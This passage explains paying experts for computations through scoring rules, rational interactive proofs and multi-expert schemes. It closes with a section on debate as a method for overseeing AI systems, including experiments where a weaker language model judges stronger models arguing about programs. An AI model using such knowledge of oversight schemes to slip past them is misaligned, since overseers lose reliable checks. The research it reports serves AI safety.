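dollars, where A is a fixed sum. On average, the squared error is smallest if z/3 is the mean level of the three barrels, so an expert who has inspected them all reports the true total. If he skips one and assumes that it is half full, he saves a dollar. The variance of a single level is 1/12, so the variance of the error in z/3 is 1/108, and skipping the barrel costs him 120/108, or about 1.11 dollars. He therefore inspects all three.

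The squared term reduces an honest expert's pay by 6.67 dollars on average because the barrels differ. If A is 9.67 dollars, he earns 3 dollars on average, which just covers the cost of his work. The host spends 8 dollars, including the cost of her own inspection, instead of the 15 dollars she would spend inspecting everything herself.

But the expert could owe her more than 40 dollars if she measures an unusual barrel. If she can never charge him, she has to raise A to 120 dollars, and he then earns about 113 dollars for 3 dollars' worth of work. Azar and Micali note that the principal can keep the expert's average profit at zero only if he accepts possible losses, in which case she can charge him a fee equal to his expected profit. The problem grows with the number of inputs. For a hundred barrels, the factor of 120 would have to exceed 120,000.

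The theorem doesn't extend to products. If the host wants the product of the three levels, no payment based on a single report works unless she measures every barrel herself. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, but the theorem still doesn't apply, because it requires bounded terms and the logarithm of a level falls without limit as the barrel empties. If she knew that every barrel was at least a tenth full, the logarithms would be bounded and she could again measure just one.

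Azar and Micali prove more generally that a principal can buy the approximate value of any continuous function, to any desired accuracy, with two rounds of messages. She still needs to learn only one input. One round is not enough for all such functions unless she learns every input.

They also describe a simpler alternative, in which she occasionally checks everything. In the wine example, the host could inspect all three barrels with probability one tenth, pay slightly more than 30 dollars if she inspects them and the total is right, and pay nothing otherwise. This costs her about 4.50 dollars on average, less than the 8 dollars above. The method works just as well for products, but it fails when she can't carry out the full check. If there are a hundred experiments and each takes her a year, the full check would take a century, and the expert can't expect to live long enough to be paid.

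### Experts with private costs

All these calculations assume that the principal knows roughly what the work costs the expert. In *V3rified* (2026), Terzoglou, Gong and colleagues drop this assumption for markets where clients outsource computations to competing providers. A client has a fixed reward and wants several providers to solve the same task, so that she doesn't depend on any one of them. Each provider knows his own cost and takes part only if his share of the reward covers it.

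The client can easily check the answers and pays nothing for wrong ones, so a provider who guesses instead of doing the work earns nothing. A provider who finds it worthwhile to take part therefore also finds it worthwhile to do the work.

Suppose the reward is 100 dollars and four providers have costs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dollars. A client who knew these costs could hire all four. If she splits the reward equally among everyone who sends a solution, only the three cheapest take part, because a four-way split pays 25 dollars each, which doesn't cover the fourth provider's cost. With two providers whose costs are 1 and 99 dollars, only the first takes part, although she could hire both if she knew their costs. Terzoglou and colleagues prove that an equal split always attracts at least half as many providers as the client could hire if she knew their costs. Paying earlier solutions more, in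 the proportions 1/x, 1/(x + 1), 1/(x + 2) and so on, raises this guarantee towards 63 percent when the reward could pay for many providers.

They also propose an auction in which providers state their costs and completion times. The basic version pays each chosen provider the next higher cost on the list, so the three cheapest would get 20, 30 and 40 dollars. The full version also reserves a place for a fast and expensive provider. The auction can guarantee both a fast solution and many participants, which payment rules based only on when solutions arrive can't do in general.

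A principal who buys counts by the Brier rule couldn't simply hire the lowest bidder in such an auction. An expert who plans to answer "half" without computing anything has no computing costs, so he can underbid everyone who intends to compute the count. The principal would first have to scale up the payments until computing the count was worthwhile even for the most expensive expert she might hire.

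## Payment compared with proof, with one expert and with several

Every payment scheme works only if the expert cares about his pay. If he would rather see the host's party fail, he can give her a wrong count and lose only a fraction of a cent. An interactive proof protects her from false claims whatever his motives. He can convince her of a true claim with a probability of at least two thirds, but nobody, however powerful their computer, can convince her of a false one with a probability above one third. By repeating the proof, she can make both kinds of error as rare as she likes.

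This protection takes more work than a single random draw. The standard proof for counts, which goes back to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, needs one round for each variable. Take again the formula (x₁ or x₂) and x₃, which three of the eight guest lists satisfy. The principal first rewrites it as a polynomial,

$$
(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)\,x_3,
$$

which equals 1 for every list that works and 0 for every other list. From here on, both parties calculate with remainders after division by 101.

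Suppose the expert claims that the count is 4, and the principal asks him how it depends on x₁. The true answer is x₁ + 1, because one working list leaves Alice out and two include her. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so to match his claim he has to send a different line, such as 2x₁ + 1, whose values add up to 4. She then sets x₁ to a random number between 0 and 100, say 5. The true line gives 6 and the false one gives 11, so he now has to defend another false claim, that the remaining sum is 11 when x₁ is 5.

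Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a false line matches the true one at the value she draws with a probability of at most 1/101. She does the same with x₂ and x₃, then calculates the polynomial at her three random values herself. A false count passes with a probability of at most 3/101, or about 3 percent.

In the count scheme, the same lie costs the expert 1/64 of the budget. With a hundred variables, the proof takes a hundred rounds and still exposes almost every false count, provided a larger number replaces 101. The payment scheme still takes one message, but the expert loses almost nothing for a count that is off by one.

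### Many rounds and few rounds

If the number of rounds may grow polynomially, payment schemes and interactive proofs can solve exactly the same problems, those in PSPACE. The fixed payments of 1, 1/2 and 0 turn any interactive proof into a payment scheme, so payment schemes can solve every problem that proofs can. They can solve no others because a computer with polynomial memory can work out the expert's best replies itself. It goes through the possible conversations one at a time, averages over the principal's coin tosses and picks the message with the highest average payment wherever the expert speaks.

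With a fixed number of rounds, payments can settle every problem in the counting hierarchy, while ordinary proofs seem able to settle far less. Babai and Moran showed that one question and one reply can replace any fixed number of rounds, and everything that such a short proof can establish lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 that if short proofs could show that a formula has no solutions, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that level. Short proofs of the exact number of solutions would show this whenever the number is 0.

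Payment has an advantage here partly because a paid expert can say "no" without proving it, but more because it works even when a wrong answer changes the probabilities only slightly. An error of one in the count barely changes the probability that the sample bit is 1. A principal who has to accept or reject the claimed count must detect that change, which takes either an enormous number of draws or a series of rounds that enlarges it. If she pays the expert instead, she doesn't have to detect it, because he takes it into account when he chooses his report.

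Most of the additional reach therefore depends on penalties that shrink exponentially. Azar's argument shows that if the principal has only a polynomial budget and a fixed number of rounds, everything she can buy lies in the polynomial hierarchy. She can still buy the answer "no guest list works", which short proofs probably can't establish, but not exact counts.

### When a payment scheme becomes a proof

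In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh give a condition under which a principal can turn a payment scheme into an ordinary proof. She replaces the payments with lottery tickets, so that the expert's average payment becomes his chance of winning. If he wins, she accepts the claim that the true answer is "yes", whatever answer he gave.

Write u(x) for the highest average payment that the expert can earn on problem x. The principal now accepts with a probability of u(x) if he plays as well as he can. To get a proof, she needs this probability to be noticeably higher on every problem whose answer is "yes" than on any problem whose answer is "no":

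$$
\min_{\text{yes-problems } x} u(x) \;>\; \max_{\text{no-problems } x} u(x) + \frac{1}{\gamma(n)},
$$

where x ranges over all problems of length n, and γ grows no faster than a polynomial. If this holds, she can repeat the scheme and accept if the expert wins often enough. The number of repetitions grows roughly with the square of γ. She also has to know where to draw the line between "often enough" and "too seldom", which the theorem takes for granted.

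This condition is about what honest experts earn on different problems, whereas a large reward gap means that a right answer earns much more than a wrong answer to the same problem.

The fixed prices for a guest list satisfy this condition. If some list works, the expert can earn 1, and if none does, he can earn at most 1/2. The principal can run the lottery ten times and accept only if he wins every time. She then always accepts when he has a working list, and accepts with probability at most 1/1024 when none exists.

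The #SAT scheme fails the condition. Suppose the principal uses it to find out whether more than half of all lists work. With payments scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an honest expert earns 1 − p + p² on average, where p is the fraction of lists that work. This is 0.76 whether 60 percent or 40 percent of the lists work, and 1 if none work. If the principal ignored the expert's answer and looked only at whether he won, she would be most likely to accept when none or all of the lists work.

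A different scoring rule removes this overlap. In the repaired lottery, the bidder's profit was qb − q²/2. If the principal pays this amount plus 1/2, the payment stays between 0 and 1, and an honest expert earns

$$
\frac12 + \frac{p^2}{2}
$$

on average. This rises with p, so he earns more on every formula with a majority of solutions than on any formula without one. But the distance can be tiny. With twenty guests, going from exactly half of the lists to one more raises his average payment by about 5 × 10⁻⁷. To detect that reliably, the principal would have to repeat the scheme more than a trillion times, although there are only about a million lists to try.

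No other one-round rule is likely to do better. The expert speaks before the principal tosses any coins, so the principal could run all the repetitions in parallel after a single message. If a rule met the condition, majority questions would therefore have one-message proofs, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

### A team with a shared payment

A principal can also question several experts separately. They may agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once she starts. In Chen and colleagues' model, she pays the team a single amount, which the members divide in shares fixed in advance. The shares can be unequal but can't depend on the messages, the coin tosses or the amount paid, so each member earns the most when the team does.

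Questioning experts separately lets the principal use answers too long to write down. In Azar's audit of a circuit, the expert states the output of every gate, which he can't do if there are 2¹⁰⁰ gates. With two experts, the principal picks a random gate and asks the first expert for its type, its inputs and the values of all these gates. She then picks one of them and asks the second expert for its value. Since the second expert hears only a gate's number and answers only once, his possible answers form a fixed table of values that the first expert has to match.

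The principal pays 1 if the answers agree with each other and with the rules of the circuit, and 0 otherwise. If the circuit has g gates, any false result lowers the average payment by at least 1/(3g). The principal can evaluate circuits of exponential size this way, provided she can quickly find out how any given gate is connected.

With two experts, ordinary proofs can handle the problems in the class NEXP. NEXP resembles NP, but its certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Suppose a host with a hundred potential guests wants a rule book that prescribes fish or meat for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible guest lists. The book must meet an enormous number of conditions, each of which involves only three entries and is easy to check. Deciding whether such a book exists is a problem in NEXP. The book is too long to send to her, but two experts can convince her that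 it exists by answering questions about its entries.

The fixed prices of 1, 1/2 and 0 work for this proof too, and any wrong answer costs the team at least 1/6, so the principal can buy both "yes" and "no" answers. Ordinary proofs can establish only "yes" unless NEXP is closed under swapping "yes" and "no", which most researchers doubt. With a single expert, being able to buy both answers doesn't widen the overall range of problems covered, because PSPACE is closed under such swaps.

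### A scoring rule that selects the best rule book

The proof for NEXP is complicated, and Chen and colleagues offer a simpler scheme based on the Brier rule:

1. The first expert reports how many conditions the team's rule book meets. The answer is "yes" only if it meets them all.
2. The principal draws two conditions at random. She asks the first expert for the six entries involved and the second expert for one of the six.
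3. If the two disagree about that entry, she fines the team 1.
4. If the entries violate the first condition, she pays nothing.
5. Otherwise, she treats the report as a forecast of whether the entries meet the second condition, and pays the Brier score with the constant +1, divided by 11.

In the count scheme, the expert reports a fraction that he can't change. Here the experts choose the rule book, and with it the true fraction p of conditions that it meets. The Brier rule pays most when the outcome is certain, so on its own it would reward a book that meets no conditions as much as one that meets them all. Step 4 prevents this. If the team reports truthfully about its book, it earns

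$$
\frac{p\,(2-2p+2p^2)}{11}
$$

on average. This always rises with p, so the experts pick the best book there is. They earn 0.182 if it meets every condition, 0.149 if it meets 90 percent of them, and nothing if it meets none.

Dividing by 11 ensures that inconsistent answers bring the experts an average loss. If the first expert gives one entry that differs from his colleague's, the principal catches the team with probability 1/6. The largest possible payment is 2/11, so the team earns at most −1/6 + (5/6)(2/11) = −1/66 on average. With a divisor of 10, it could break even.

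This scheme needs only a few calculations beyond evaluating the two conditions, but a team that reports a false count may lose only an exponentially small amount. The scheme based on an ordinary proof imposes a large penalty but needs far more computation and communication. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a scheme can combine a large penalty with this little work for the principal.

### Two experts are enough

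In the conference version of *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen and colleagues showed that two experts and five rounds suffice for every problem that a cooperating team can settle, but left open whether fewer rounds would do. In the later full version, they reduced this to three rounds, which is the minimum. They count messages from the experts and from the principal as separate rounds, so the three rounds are an answer, a set of questions and a set of replies. With fewer rounds, the principal could never use a reply to one of her questions, so a single expert could send everything himself.

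When penalties are constant or polynomial, the three-round schemes keep them at the same order. The construction for exponentially small penalties is different. Suppose the principal wants to shorten a long conversation with a large team. She gives the first expert all the random choices she would have made, and he writes out the whole conversation. She gives the second expert a random string, as if it were the beginning of her conversation with one member of the team, and he writes that member's next message.

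If the string differs from what the first expert wrote, she pays nothing. If it matches, she compares the two versions of the next message, fines the team if they differ and otherwise pays it a small amount. When the beginning of the conversation is 100 bits long, a match occurs about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Perfectly rational experts would still answer truthfully, although they would almost never be paid. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, use a similar construction and conclude that exponentially small penalties don't lead to meaningful schemes.

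### Experts who inform on each other

The same paper describes a scheme that pays each expert separately, so that one can profit from exposing another. Its example is a colouring problem, which can be restated as a seating plan. A host has three tables, and guests who can't stand each other must not share one. She asks the first expert for a plan and, without reading it, asks the second whether it is valid. If the second objects, he has to name two enemies at the same table, and she looks up only those two seats.

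| What happens | First expert earns | Second expert earns |
|---|---|---|
| The first says that no plan exists | $1 | not specified |
| The first sends a plan and the second approves it | $2 | $1 |
| The second names a real clash | $0 | $2 |
| The second names a clash that isn't there | $2 | $0 |

The second expert earns the most by approving a valid plan and exposing a bad one. The first can foresee this, so he sends a valid plan if there is one and otherwise says "none" and collects his dollar. A wrong answer costs him a dollar however many guests there are. But if the two could make a binding agreement beforehand, they could submit a bad plan, approve it and share three dollars.

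For longer conversations, Chen and colleagues require each expert's reply to be his best at every point where he might have to speak, even points that honest play never reaches, and whatever he believes about how the conversation got there. The utility gap then measures how much at least one expert loses, somewhere in the conversation, if the principal ends up with the wrong answer.

Separate payments also remove the temptation that arises when one question depends on the answer to another. Suppose the principal has a hundred NEXP questions and needs each answer to work out the next question. The first expert sends all hundred answers and the conclusion. She checks that the conclusion follows from the answers, picks one question at random and puts it to two other experts, whom she pays for that question alone. The first expert earns 1 if his answer to it matches theirs and 0 otherwise.

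With several experts, an expert gains nothing by steering the principal towards more profitable questions, because somebody else collects the payment for them. A false answer costs him 1/100 on average, and the principal doesn't need the steeply falling weights that she uses with a single expert.

The table shows which problems each kind of team can solve. A polynomial-time computation makes the NEXP queries in the first two rows, and an exponential-time computation makes them in the last row.

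| Guaranteed penalty, as a share of the budget | Cooperating experts | Non-cooperating experts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A fixed number of NEXP questions | The same |
| At least one over a polynomial | Polynomially many NEXP questions, all written down in advance | Polynomially many NEXP questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers |
| Exponentially small | Exponentially many NEXP questions of polynomial length | The same |

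Letting questions depend on earlier replies makes no difference in the first row, because the computation can prepare for every possible series of replies. With three yes-or-no questions, for example, there are at most seven questions it might need to ask, and it can ask all seven at once. In the last row, an exponential-time computation can ask every possible question of the permitted length.

### Experts who oppose each other

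In a refereed game, one expert argues for "yes" and another for "no", and one can win only if the other loses. Suppose they disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps that uses little memory. The principal asks both what the memory contained after half a million steps. If they agree, the dispute is about the second half, and otherwise it is about the first. After about twenty such questions, she has narrowed the dispute to a single step, which she carries out herself.

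The method relies on one of the experts being honest. If both give the same false result, the principal has no dispute to settle. The seating scheme doesn't need this assumption, because it pays a greedy expert to contradict a false answer. Refereed games also probably cover fewer problems. With polynomially many rounds, and experts who remember what they have said, they can settle exactly the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. These all lie in NEXP, which most researchers believe is larger.

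In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game of this kind, called debate, for overseeing AI systems. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, compare debate with proofs by one or two experts, using neural networks as the experts and the principal. In one experiment, a weaker language model judges whether a program meets its specification while stronger models argue about it. The weaker model learns from examples with known answers, which a principal buying a count doesn't have. After a change in the training method, debate did particularly well at reducing the share of programs that the weaker model always misjudged, but Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such methods are far from ready to guarantee safety.

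They also report a result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who treat human judgement as a black box and show that, under suitable assumptions, debate can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of queries to that judgement. The count scheme also appears to need few judgements, since it evaluates the formula only once. If a person rather than a formula decided which guest lists work, and decided consistently, the principal could pay an expert for the number of acceptable lists and need only one judgement from that person, though the penalty for a small error would still be tiny. The interactive proof for counts wouldn't work, because it would require the person to judge meaningless guest lists, such as one on which Alice appears five times.
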